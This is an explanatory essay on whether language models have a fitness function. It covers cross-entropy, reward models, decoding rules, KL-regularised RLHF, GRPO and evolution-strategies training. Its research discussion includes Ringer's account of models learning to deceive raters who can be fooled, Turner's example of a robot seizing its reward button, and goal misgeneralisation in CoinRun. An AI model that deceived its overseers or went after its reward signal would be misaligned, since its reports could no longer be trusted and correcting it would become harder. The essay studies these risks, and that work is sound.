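# Do language models have a fitness function? Token selection and reward optimisation compared

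## How a language model is trained and how it picks a token

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1*, the opening of a course on how developers train such models, that the model uses the tokens so far to give a probability to every token that could come next, and produces a whole text by repeating that step. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Each contains a neural network with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

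Developers set those weights with a training program that scores the model's output, changes the weights slightly in a way that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This resembles evolutionary computing, where programs breed solutions to a problem and keep the ones that score best on a "fitness function", which raises the question of whether a language model has one too. It is harder to say whether any such function still operates after training, when the model picks its next word. People disagree about that, partly because they mean different things by "has".

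### Fitness, loss, reward and utility

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good solution by imitating breeding. Say a haulage firm needs a delivery schedule. The program starts with a population of random schedules and scores each one on how well it does the job. It deletes the worst, makes new schedules by copying the best with random changes or by mixing two of them, and then repeats the process. The rule that produces the scores is called a fitness function because the program uses them to decide which candidates to keep or copy. Without that selection, the search would do little better than picking schedules at random. The scores need not mean anything in absolute terms, and some algorithms need only a comparison showing which of two candidates is better.

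Evolutionary computing took the word "fitness" from biology, where it means something else. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) compares the quantities that go by that name. The simplest is absolute fitness, the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect over one life cycle. Relative fitness compares a type's expected share of the next generation with that of its rivals. The Malthusian parameter is the rate at which a lineage grows per unit of time. Types with the same absolute fitness can have different Malthusian parameters. An organism that gives birth at a rate of 0.2 and dies at a rate of 0.1 leaves 2 offspring on average, and its lineage grows at 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If both rates double, it still leaves 2 offspring on average, but its lineage grows at 0.2. After a disaster has thinned the population, selection favours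 the faster-growing type.

Plants in a meadow live or die, and a biologist works out these numbers afterwards. Nothing in the meadow calculates them. In an evolutionary algorithm, the program computes the number first, and survival depends on it. Much of the argument about language models depends on this difference between a score that an observer can use to describe a system and a score that a mechanism calculates and acts on.

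A loss is a number that training reduces. The most important one for language models is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models from scratch, calculates that the loss is about 0.693 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.605 if it gave 0.01. With a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

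A reward is a number that training pushes up. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, defines it in its *Definitions* glossary as a single number for how desirable an action or a state is. The difference in sign from a loss is trivial, since pushing a loss down is the same as pushing its negative up. The practical difference is that cross-entropy requires the right answer for each token, while a reward requires only a judgement of something the model has already written. A reward can therefore be used where nobody could write down the one right answer, as with a request to explain opportunity cost.

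Verdicts from people are slow to collect, so developers often train a second network to predict them. This is the reward model. It learns from pairs of responses in which somebody has marked the better one, and it gives each response a score r such that

probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The formula gives 0.731 for scores of 2 and 1, and also for scores of 102 and 101. Only differences in reward are meaningful, as Lambert points out in *Course Prereqs*, a set of refresher slides for the same course.

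In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's choices can be described as picking the outcome with the higher number. An observer attributes this function to the agent, whereas a reward comes from outside the model during training. Even after millions of rewards, it can remain unclear whether any useful utility function describes the model's later behaviour.

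Neither loss nor reward is strictly a fitness function in the evolutionary sense, because training normally uses the score to adjust the weights of one network, not to select among a population of networks. But both similarly affect which behaviour lasts. They fit a looser definition well enough, in which a fitness function is a rule that gives each candidate a number, and some process uses that number to decide which candidates to keep or reproduce.

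### What each stage of training scores

Pretraining comes first and uses enormous quantities of text and code from the web. The training program takes a stretch of, say, five tokens and has the network predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, which makes four predictions. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in it. The score at this stage is the cross-entropy loss on every token. Raschka notes that this objective contains no direct label for factual correctness, helpfulness or following instructions. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

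The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, usually after some further pretraining on better text, though Lambert calls the boundary between the two fuzzy. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model on them. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it is calculated only on the response tokens, with the instruction as context. A base model given a question may well continue with more questions, whereas a fine-tuned model tends to answer it.

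Reinforcement learning changes what gets scored. In its terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The situation is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is the reward model's estimate of how well people would like the whole response. Single tokens no longer have a right answer, because a word near the beginning may turn out to be a good choice only because of what comes two paragraphs later.

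Developers do not let the reward model's score have everything its own way. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a saved earlier copy, the reference model, and they measure the drift with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two probability distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over every possible output x, of P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In pretraining, the cross-entropy averaged over text equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so lowering the loss brings the model's distribution closer to the text's.

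For some tasks, a program called a verifier can check the answer, so nobody needs to predict what people would like. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the textbook, Lambert gives the example of summing all primes below 20. The verifier extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the verifier runs tests, such as checking that a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. The score is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, however the model arrived at its answer, although some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully in this way. This training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas instruction tuning goes over its data once or twice.

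Then developers freeze the weights and people use the model. In ordinary use, no training program scores the model's output, so there is no loss or reward. Isola (2024), in *Lecture 24* of MIT's course on deep learning, lists several ways to adapt a model during deployment. Prompting changes what the model does without changing its weights. Test-time training and continual learning do change the weights after release, so for systems that rely on them, training and use are much less clearly separated.

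### One step of generation

Given the context "She poured the tea into the", the program splits the text into tokens and feeds them through the network. The final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a decoding rule, which is ordinary code outside the network, uses those probabilities to pick one token. The program adds that token to the end of the context and repeats the procedure until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. Reasoning models use the same loop to write the long "thinking" passages that come before their answers.

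Training uses the same probabilities in a different loop, as Raschka describes. During training the program already has the whole passage, so the network can process every position in one pass, and the cross-entropy loss compares each prediction with the token that followed. During generation the following token doesn't exist yet, so the loss has no token to compare the prediction with.

To see the arithmetic, shrink the vocabulary to three tokens and invent some logits: 3 for "cup", 2 for "pot" and 0 for "sea". Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

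probability of a token = e^(its logit) / (the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

That gives 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 (they don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding). The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "cup" is one higher than the logit for "pot", which makes "cup" e times as probable, and adding ten to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. If this were a training text and the next word were "cup", the loss would be 0.349; for "pot" it would be 1.349 and for "sea" 3.349. Softmax is also the exact solution of an optimisation problem, and one view of the subject is based on this fact.

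The simplest decoding rule is sampling. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "cup" if the number is below 0.705, "pot" if it is between 0.705 and 0.965, and "sea" otherwise. In a thousand runs, it would pick "sea" about 35 times.

Temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a lower-ranked token. The program divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 6, 4 and 0, and the probabilities 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. At 2, the logits become 1.5, 1 and 0, and the probabilities 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The same example can illustrate the KL divergence. With P as the distribution at 0.5 and Q as the one at 1, the divergence is 0.094. Swapping them gives 0.145, mostly because the distribution at 0.5 gives "sea" a probability of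 only 0.002, while the one at 1 gives it 0.035.

Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, here "cup", instead of drawing one at random. Temperature sampling approaches greedy choice as the temperature approaches zero. Two other rules keep the randomness but exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, "cup" alone is not enough at 0.705, but "cup" and "pot" together reach 0.965, so the program keeps both and rescales their probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269.

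| Decoding rule | "cup" | "pot" | "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 2, temperature 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9, temperature 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

Top-k and top-p keep the same tokens here only because of the numbers in this example. At temperature 2, the two most likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.878, just under 0.9, so top-p would include "sea" while top-k with k = 2 would still exclude it. The probability 0.731 matches the reward model's result for scores of 2 and 1 because softmax over two options is the same formula, with logits in place of rewards.

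All of these rules choose one token at a time, so they can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose the most probable token after "cup" has a probability of only 0.3, while the most probable token after "pot" has a probability of 0.9. Greedy choice takes "cup" and produces a two-token sequence with a probability of 0.705 × 0.3, about 0.21. It misses the sequence that starts with "pot", which has a probability of 0.259 × 0.9, about 0.23. Beam search is the standard remedy. It keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each by every possible token, ranks the results by total log-probability (the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities) and prunes back to the fixed number. With a width of two, it would keep both "cup" and "pot" and find the more probable pair. Lambert rates beam search as great for translation and bland for open-ended writing.

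The weights were the same in all these cases. Lambert is careful to separate the distribution from the procedure that samples it, which is important to the question about fitness. Someone who says "the model chose" a token is referring to both a network shaped by training and a few lines of code with a setting that an engineer can change in seconds.

### Four senses of "has a fitness function"

Greedy choice meets the loose definition of a fitness function, because it gives every candidate token a number and keeps the token with the highest one. But that number is the token's probability of coming next, and people who ask whether language models have a fitness function usually mean some measure of how good the output is. The phrase "has a fitness function" could mean at least four different things.

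In one sense, a system has a fitness function if one was used to select it. For example, an evolutionary algorithm might design an aircraft bracket by scoring candidate shapes for strength and weight. Those scores explain the bracket's shape, but the bracket calculates nothing once it is installed, and the scoring program could have been deleted years ago.

Another claim is that the system can be described as optimising a fitness function. Light passing from air into water bends so that its path takes less time than any neighbouring path. Physicists find this description useful without thinking that the light compares routes. But a function can be constructed for any behaviour so that it is highest for exactly that behaviour. A description is therefore informative only if it is simpler than a list of what the system did, or if it predicts what the system will do next.

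A much stronger claim is that the system computes a fitness function while running. A traditional chess program does this by scoring each position it could reach and playing towards the highest score. The claim can be tested by finding the score inside the program, changing it, and seeing whether the move changes. A program can compute a fitness function without having been selected by one, since a programmer may have written the scoring rule by hand.

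Finally, a fitness function outside the system may filter its outputs. In best-of-n, a program generates n outputs from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model or verifier scores highest. Similarly, when a newspaper editor prints one of a photographer's two hundred pictures, the choice depends heavily on the editor's standards, whatever the photographer had in mind. Isola classifies best-of-n as search, along with beam search, and separates it from the methods that train a model.

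Five views of language models are current, and they are about different senses:

- The score acts only during training. Loss and reward shaped the weights and then dropped out of the picture, so the model was selected by a fitness function and, on this view, does not compute one while running.
- The trained probabilities encode a reward. Someone who knows the probabilities before and after fine-tuning can work back to a reward that the change would serve, which is a claim about what the model can be described as optimising.
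- The decoding rule is itself an optimiser. For ordinary sampling this is again a claim about description, but greedy choice and beam search really do compute scores and compare them while running, in code outside the network.
- The surrounding system supplies the score. This is about outputs that a fitness function filters, and it locates the function in the reward model, verifier or search program wrapped around the network.
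- The network can learn to pursue a score. This is the claim that a trained model computes something like a fitness function while running, inside its own weights, and acts on the result.

Most of these views are compatible. The main conflict is between the view that the score is used only during training and the view that a network can learn to pursue a score. Which is right may vary by model, since training could lead one model to pursue a score without having that effect on another.

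## The view that the score acts only during training

The simplest argument that a language model has a fitness function only during training is that scores cannot affect what the model writes once developers freeze its weights. The company could then delete the loss function, the reward model and every score they ever produced, and the model would write exactly as before. How far this argument applies depends on exactly what the training program does with the score, which takes a little calculus to explain.

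### What the loss does in pretraining

Take the tea example again, with logits of 3 for "cup", 2 for "pot" and 0 for "sea", and suppose the training text continues with "pot". Writing z for a logit and substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

loss = log( e^z(cup) + e^z(pot) + e^z(sea) ) − z(pot)

The training program needs the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each logit changes. Differentiating the first term with respect to any logit gives that token's probability. The second term contributes −1 for "pot" and nothing for the others. So

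gradient for the true token = its probability − 1

gradient for every other token = its probability

In the example, the gradient is 0.705 for "cup", −0.741 for "pot" and 0.035 for "sea". The program moves against the gradient, so it pushes "cup" down, "pot" up and "sea" down a little. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from the logits would raise the probability of "pot" from 0.259 to 0.288. The program can change the logits only through the network's weights. It works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the logits (backpropagation), then changes billions of weights by tiny amounts.

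The true token enters this calculation only as the −1, and the network did not have that token when it produced these logits. The calculation does not use the value of the loss, 1.349. Developers monitor the loss during training, but the program could train the model without computing it.

Over a whole body of text, the average gradient for a token in a given context is the model's probability for it minus how often it actually comes next. Training therefore stops changing the probability when the two match. If "sea" follows this context one time in twenty, a perfectly trained model gives it a probability of 0.05. Sampling at temperature 1 will then produce "sea" one time in twenty, whereas a program that picked words to be right as often as possible would never produce it.

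### What the reward does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no true token to subtract. The basic method, called a policy gradient, makes an answer more or less likely according to how well it did:

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log( probability of the answer )

The advantage measures how much better an answer did than a baseline. A popular method called GRPO calculates it from a group of answers to the same prompt. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) explains that developers therefore don't need to train a separate network to estimate it. Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and the verifier gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for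 each of the others.

The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so every token in the answer gets a push multiplied by the same number, the advantage. Before that multiplication, the push on the logits is the pretraining gradient with its sign reversed and the model's own token in place of the true one. If the correct answer had contained "pot" at our position, the push after multiplication would be 1.28 for "pot", −1.22 for "cup" and −0.06 for "sea". In effect, training uses the successful answer as training text with extra weight, and the failures as text to avoid.

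Subtracting the mean lets the program learn from the three failures, whose updates would otherwise be multiplied by zero. But normalising also discards information. An answer that scored 0.01 among three zeros would get the same 1.73, and four correct answers would produce no update because none scored above the average.

In this standard set-up, the prompt and the answer pass through the network as tokens. The reward is applied afterwards as a multiplier on the update and is never an input to the network.

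The view doesn't hold for a system whose developers include the score in the model's input while it runs. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) describes a program that adds the model's earlier answers and their rewards to the prompt. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash all learned to classify text this way with no change to their weights. They did best when the prompt contained only the successful answers and the set-up added enough randomness for them to try different labels.

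### Selection and incentive

People often compare reinforcement learning to teaching a dog to sit. The dog gets a biscuit when it sits, and sits more often to get more biscuits. Sam Ringer argues in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, that nothing in the usual training process corresponds to the dog eating the biscuit. He asks readers to imagine training from the model's side, as if it were conscious. The model wakes up with no memories, takes some actions and passes out. It then wakes up, again with no memories, slightly more inclined to some actions than before. He compares training instead to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do, and killing the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none ever got a biscuit. He calls this selection, as opposed to incentive.

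Ringer applies the distinction to the familiar worry that, because people reward answers they approve of and can be fooled, a model will fool them to get more reward. He finds two separate stories in this. In one, raters mistakenly approve of some misleading answers and training makes such answers more common, without any motive to deceive. In the other, training happens to produce a model that chooses its actions by some internal goal, and deceiving people serves that goal. Only the second story requires training to produce such a goal, a step Ringer had previously taken for granted.

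He adds that a learned goal could not be "get more reward" because the model never sees the reward. I think most readers would now agree that this goes too far.

A language model could still pursue a high score without ever seeing its score. Nobody sees their own genetic fitness either, but a biologist could still decide to have as many descendants as possible. Pretraining text contains a lot about reinforcement learning, so a language model can represent reward without ever having received any.

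Ringer's post largely restates Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published a few months earlier. Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. As a test, he says a "reward optimizer" would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He also argues that reward is not a kind of utility function. In his view, reward only changes the network, so it doesn't express how good an outcome is, and he suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" instead.

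Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising a crisp packet and grabbing it. Later the robot works out what the button does. Turner asks why it would then want to seize the button, since its decisions come from computations about rubbish, and pressing the button would only strengthen its tendency to press buttons. A robot that cares about clean rooms has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might make the robot stop cleaning.

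Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Textbook proofs that certain algorithms end up with the reward-maximising policy require conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying everything. If those proofs applied to people, Turner points out, the existence of a very rewarding drug on the far side of the world would make anyone an addict.

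The claim about utility is the safer of the two. It fits the update formula, where the reward is only a multiplier, and the arithmetic of GRPO, where a reward of 0.01 can have the same effect as a reward of 1. The prediction about what agents will value doesn't follow from any formula. Turner limited his analysis to policy-gradient methods without an explicit model of the environment. The writer Gwern Branwen objects, in the LessWrong discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, that even these methods can produce a network that pursues reward. Turner also wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, the case relevant here.

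### CoinRun

In the best-known experimental example, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 and everything else was worth 0. The networks received only the pixels on the screen as input. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

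Then the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had selected for reaching the coin, and running right had worked equally well in every training level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

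The training method uses a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward lies ahead, which makes the critic the closest thing in the set-up to a learned fitness function. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and that having a coin on the screen made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. An agent guided by the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Its behaviour matched neither the reward nor the critic's estimate of the reward.

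The coin did influence the agents somewhat, since even those trained only with coins at the far end missed it less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have. And "move right" is itself something like a goal. Langosco and colleagues developed a test for when such descriptions are justified. It compares the probability of a path if the agent is pursuing a goal with its probability if the agent is merely following a fixed rule. In a simple grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. So a policy can be well described as pursuing a goal that nobody rewarded as such. But the researchers say explicitly that they did not show the networks searching through options internally, and an agent that sees only pixels is very different from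 a language model that can discuss its own training.

### Goals that belong to a character

Language models produce text that looks goal-directed. A model given the opening of a debt collector's letter will continue it with demands for payment, and the same model given the opening of the debtor's reply will continue it with attempts to delay payment. The same weights produce both letters, so it would be odd to attribute either aim to them.

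Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) builds a general account on this observation. It describes a model trained to predict text as a simulator and the characters in its text as "simulacra", only some of which have goals. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds make a similar case in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game settles on an object at the start, but a chatbot that claims to have done so has not. Each answer it gives rules out some objects, and at the end it names one that fits all its answers. They argue that a chatbot likewise never settles on a single character, and that the conversation only narrows the range. They add that they are proposing a vocabulary for describing the network's behaviour, not claiming that it explicitly represents these characters.

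Both accounts fit base models best. Fine-tuned assistants are less changeable, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) updates the idea for them. It proposes that pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper recommends reasoning about the Assistant's psychology much as one would about a person's.

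This account supports the view that the score acts only during training, because it explains how a system can write purposeful text without computing a score. It also makes that view less reassuring. If the same character appears in nearly every conversation and steers towards the same ends, it hardly matters to the user whether those ends belong to the model or to the character. The account also allows for a character that cares about its score.

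### Training with a literal fitness function

Ringer's analogy with dog breeding fits ordinary training poorly, because ordinary training adjusts a single network. Since 2025, though, researchers have trained language models with evolution strategies, a decades-old method that is much closer to breeding. It makes many randomly altered copies of a solution, scores them, and uses the scores to decide how to change the original. Most researchers had assumed that this could not work for networks with billions of weights.

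Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it could. In each round, their program makes 30 copies of the model and adds random noise to every weight in each copy. Every copy answers the training questions using greedy choice, so that differences in score come only from differences in weights. The program normalises the rewards just as GRPO does, so four copies with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would again get 1.73 and −0.58. Then it updates the original:

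new weights = old weights + learning rate × average of ( normalised reward × noise )

Noise that helped moves the weights in its own direction, and noise that hurt moves them the opposite way. The program never needs backpropagation.

They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to hit a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. A much smaller model went from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies and reached at most 0.5% with reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) later found evolution strategies within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and more damaging to the model's earlier abilities. The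 large lead in the first study may be partly due to how each team set up GRPO.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) use the biological vocabulary literally in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. They call the objective the "fitness", a set of weights a "genotype" and the random changes "mutations". With populations of up to 1,048,576, they trained a language model from scratch to predict the next token. They computed the fitness from cross-entropy, the same score that ordinary pretraining uses as a loss, so only the training program's use of the score differs.

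Even so, the program discards every copy after each round and keeps only the adjusted original. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that on Sudoku, copies made at the noise level used for training scored several standard deviations below the original. Smaller changes produced better copies but were a less reliable guide to which way to move the weights. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method closer to textbook evolution. Several models train in parallel and receive a "validation fitness", and the program can replace one model's weights with a copy of another's, mix the two models' training settings and mutate the result.

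The fitness function can even depend on something that no single run of the network contains. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model answers a question in one conversation and a question about that answer in another, and its score depends on how the two answers relate. Backpropagation can't carry a gradient from one conversation to the other, so the training program uses evolution strategies.

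These models had a fitness function in training, but running the finished model takes only the weights, softmax and a decoding rule. If gradient training had produced the same weights, the resulting model would behave identically. However, if only the weights matter, the training history can't settle whether the weights themselves compute some score. The network may have learned to calculate one, even though deleting the training program proves that the original score is no longer in use.

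### Models that keep learning

Developers choose whether to freeze a model's weights. If a company instead updates its chatbot every night using that day's user ratings, the score keeps affecting the chatbot. The argument from deletion then fails, because deleting the scoring program would change how the chatbot behaves next week.

Defenders of the view can reply that the score still acts only by changing the weights between answers. The chatbot writes an answer with the weights it has, the rating arrives, and the program changes the weights before the next answer. An example from Branwen illustrates this, although he was arguing for the other side. A simple network with no memory and no input chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. After training, it always chooses left. If the levers then swap and training has stopped, it goes on choosing left indefinitely. If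 training resumes, it slowly learns to choose right instead, and it is about as slow after every later swap. A system that used its rewards while choosing would switch after a few failures.

The reply works, but it weakens the claim from "the score acts only during training" to "the score acts only between answers". Anyone who wants to predict what the chatbot will be like in a month still has to consider the ratings. Branwen also suggests that a large enough network, trained through enough swaps, might learn to use the updates to its own weights as a memory, and so switch levers after a set number of updates. That would make it harder to distinguish learning from a score from using it to choose, though he presents this as a theoretical possibility, not an observation.

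Models with frozen weights can still be part of a slower feedback loop. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a model that comes up with a good explanation of a mathematical formula. People learn the explanation from ChatGPT and repeat it in papers and blogs, which then enter the training text for the next model. If the next model finds the same computation, pretraining will strengthen it, because it now predicts the text better. This can happen without the first model having any goal, and the explanation lowers the next model's loss rather than the first model's.

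## The view that the trained probabilities encode a reward

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to change a model's probabilities, so the probabilities should contain some information about the reward even after the developers delete it. For the standard form of RLHF, a short formula gives the probabilities that perfect training would produce, and inverting it gives a reward from the probabilities. The titles of two well-known papers call a language model "secretly" a reward model and a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of future reward. The mathematics in both papers is sound, but it shows less than the titles suggest.

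### The reward-tilted distribution

Suppose a user asks for a condolence note and the model has only three to offer: a stock phrase, a decent note and a thoughtful one. The reference model, the saved copy from before reward training, gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL( policy ‖ reference model )

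where β sets the price of drifting away from the reference model. Take a β of 1. Leaving the model alone gives an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so the objective is 0.5. Always sending the thoughtful note gives a reward of 2, but the KL divergence is log(1/0.1), about 2.303, and the objective falls to −0.303. The best policy lies between these two:

new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

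Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here the numerators are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, Z is 2.154, and the new probabilities are 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. The average reward is now 1.064, the KL divergence 0.297, and the objective about 0.77.

To see why no policy does better, write the objective in terms of this "tilted" distribution:

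objective = β log Z − β × KL( policy ‖ tilted distribution )

Z depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β, so training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals the tilted distribution.

A smaller β makes drift cheaper, and the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward:

| β | Stock phrase | Decent note | Thoughtful note |
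|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.315 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

β looks like the sampling temperature, but it does a different job. β divides only the reward, whereas temperature acts on the whole trained probability, including the part that comes from the reference model. Treat each note as a single token and sample the policy trained at a β of 1 with a temperature of 0.5. The probabilities become 0.229, 0.423 and 0.348, so most of the gain goes to the decent note. Training with a β of 0.5 instead would have given 0.072, 0.268 and 0.660. Greedy choice from the policy trained at a β of 1 would always send the decent note, even though the reward model prefers the thoughtful one. The trained probabilities mix what was likely with what earned reward, so picking the most probable answer doesn't maximise either.

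In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call the bottom row of the table "distribution collapse". Without a penalty, any probability left on a lower-scoring answer lowers the expected reward, so the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. A better reward model wouldn't prevent this. Even if the thoughtful note is the best of the three, most people would not want a model that sends it to every bereaved family. Researchers have seen milder forms of collapse, as repetitive or less fluent output, in translation, summarisation, story generation and code.

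Korbak and colleagues point out that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that procedures such as sampling many answers and taking the majority depend on having one. They accept that there is a case for saying a translator needs only the best translation.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the tilted formula as Bayes' rule for updating a probability given evidence. The reference model supplies the prior probability of each answer, e^(reward/β) is the likelihood, and the trained policy is the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the posterior is the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

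A likelihood can't be greater than 1, so the derivation requires rewards of zero or below. Subtracting 2 from each of the three rewards meets this requirement without changing the policy, because the constant cancels in Z. The likelihoods are then 0.135, 0.368 and 1. An editor who drew notes from the reference model and kept each with a probability equal to its likelihood would throw away about 71% of them. The remaining notes would be stock, decent and thoughtful in the proportions 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. A β of 0.25 raises each likelihood to the fourth power, as if four such editors all had to accept a note independently.

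On this reading, the fine-tuned model is still a model of text, but of the text that a particular judge would accept. Training can then go wrong in two ways: developers may choose the wrong target distribution, or training may fail to reach the right one. The reading also suggests other ways to reach the target. One is to generate answers and discard the unacceptable ones. Another is to use feedback from the start of pretraining. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's doctoral thesis (2024), reports that this tends to work better than introducing feedback only at supervised fine-tuning.

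Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework at all. They argue that reinforcement learning without the penalty makes models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well, so the matching explains the success. The algebra can't settle this, because the two lines for the objective above are equal and a program that maximises one maximises the other. Their argument therefore depends on the experiments, especially on whether training without a penalty does make models degenerate.

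### Covering a target and concentrating on it

Pretraining also moves a model's distribution towards a target, the distribution of the training text, but it uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from reward training. Pretraining minimises KL(text ‖ model), which averages over the text and heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something the text contains. Reward training minimises KL(model ‖ tilted distribution), which averages over the model's own answers. This heavily penalises a model that often writes something the tilted distribution makes improbable, but only mildly penalises one that leaves out part of what that distribution contains.

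The direction of the divergence matters only when the model can't match its target exactly, because an exact match would bring both divergences to zero. Suppose the target gives a formal reply and a casual reply a probability of 0.495 each, and a muddled mixture of the two 0.01. Suppose also that a very limited model can only either spread its probability evenly over all three replies or give the formal reply 0.98 and the others 0.01 each.

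| Divergence | Spread evenly | Committed to formal |
|---|---|---|
| KL(target ‖ model), as in pretraining | 0.356 | 1.593 |
| KL(model ‖ target), as in reward training | 0.905 | 0.630 |

The direction used in pretraining favours the even spread, although a third of the replies will then be muddled. The direction used in reward training favours committing to one kind of reply, and the casual reply almost disappears. This adds to the effect of β, which can make the target itself narrow.

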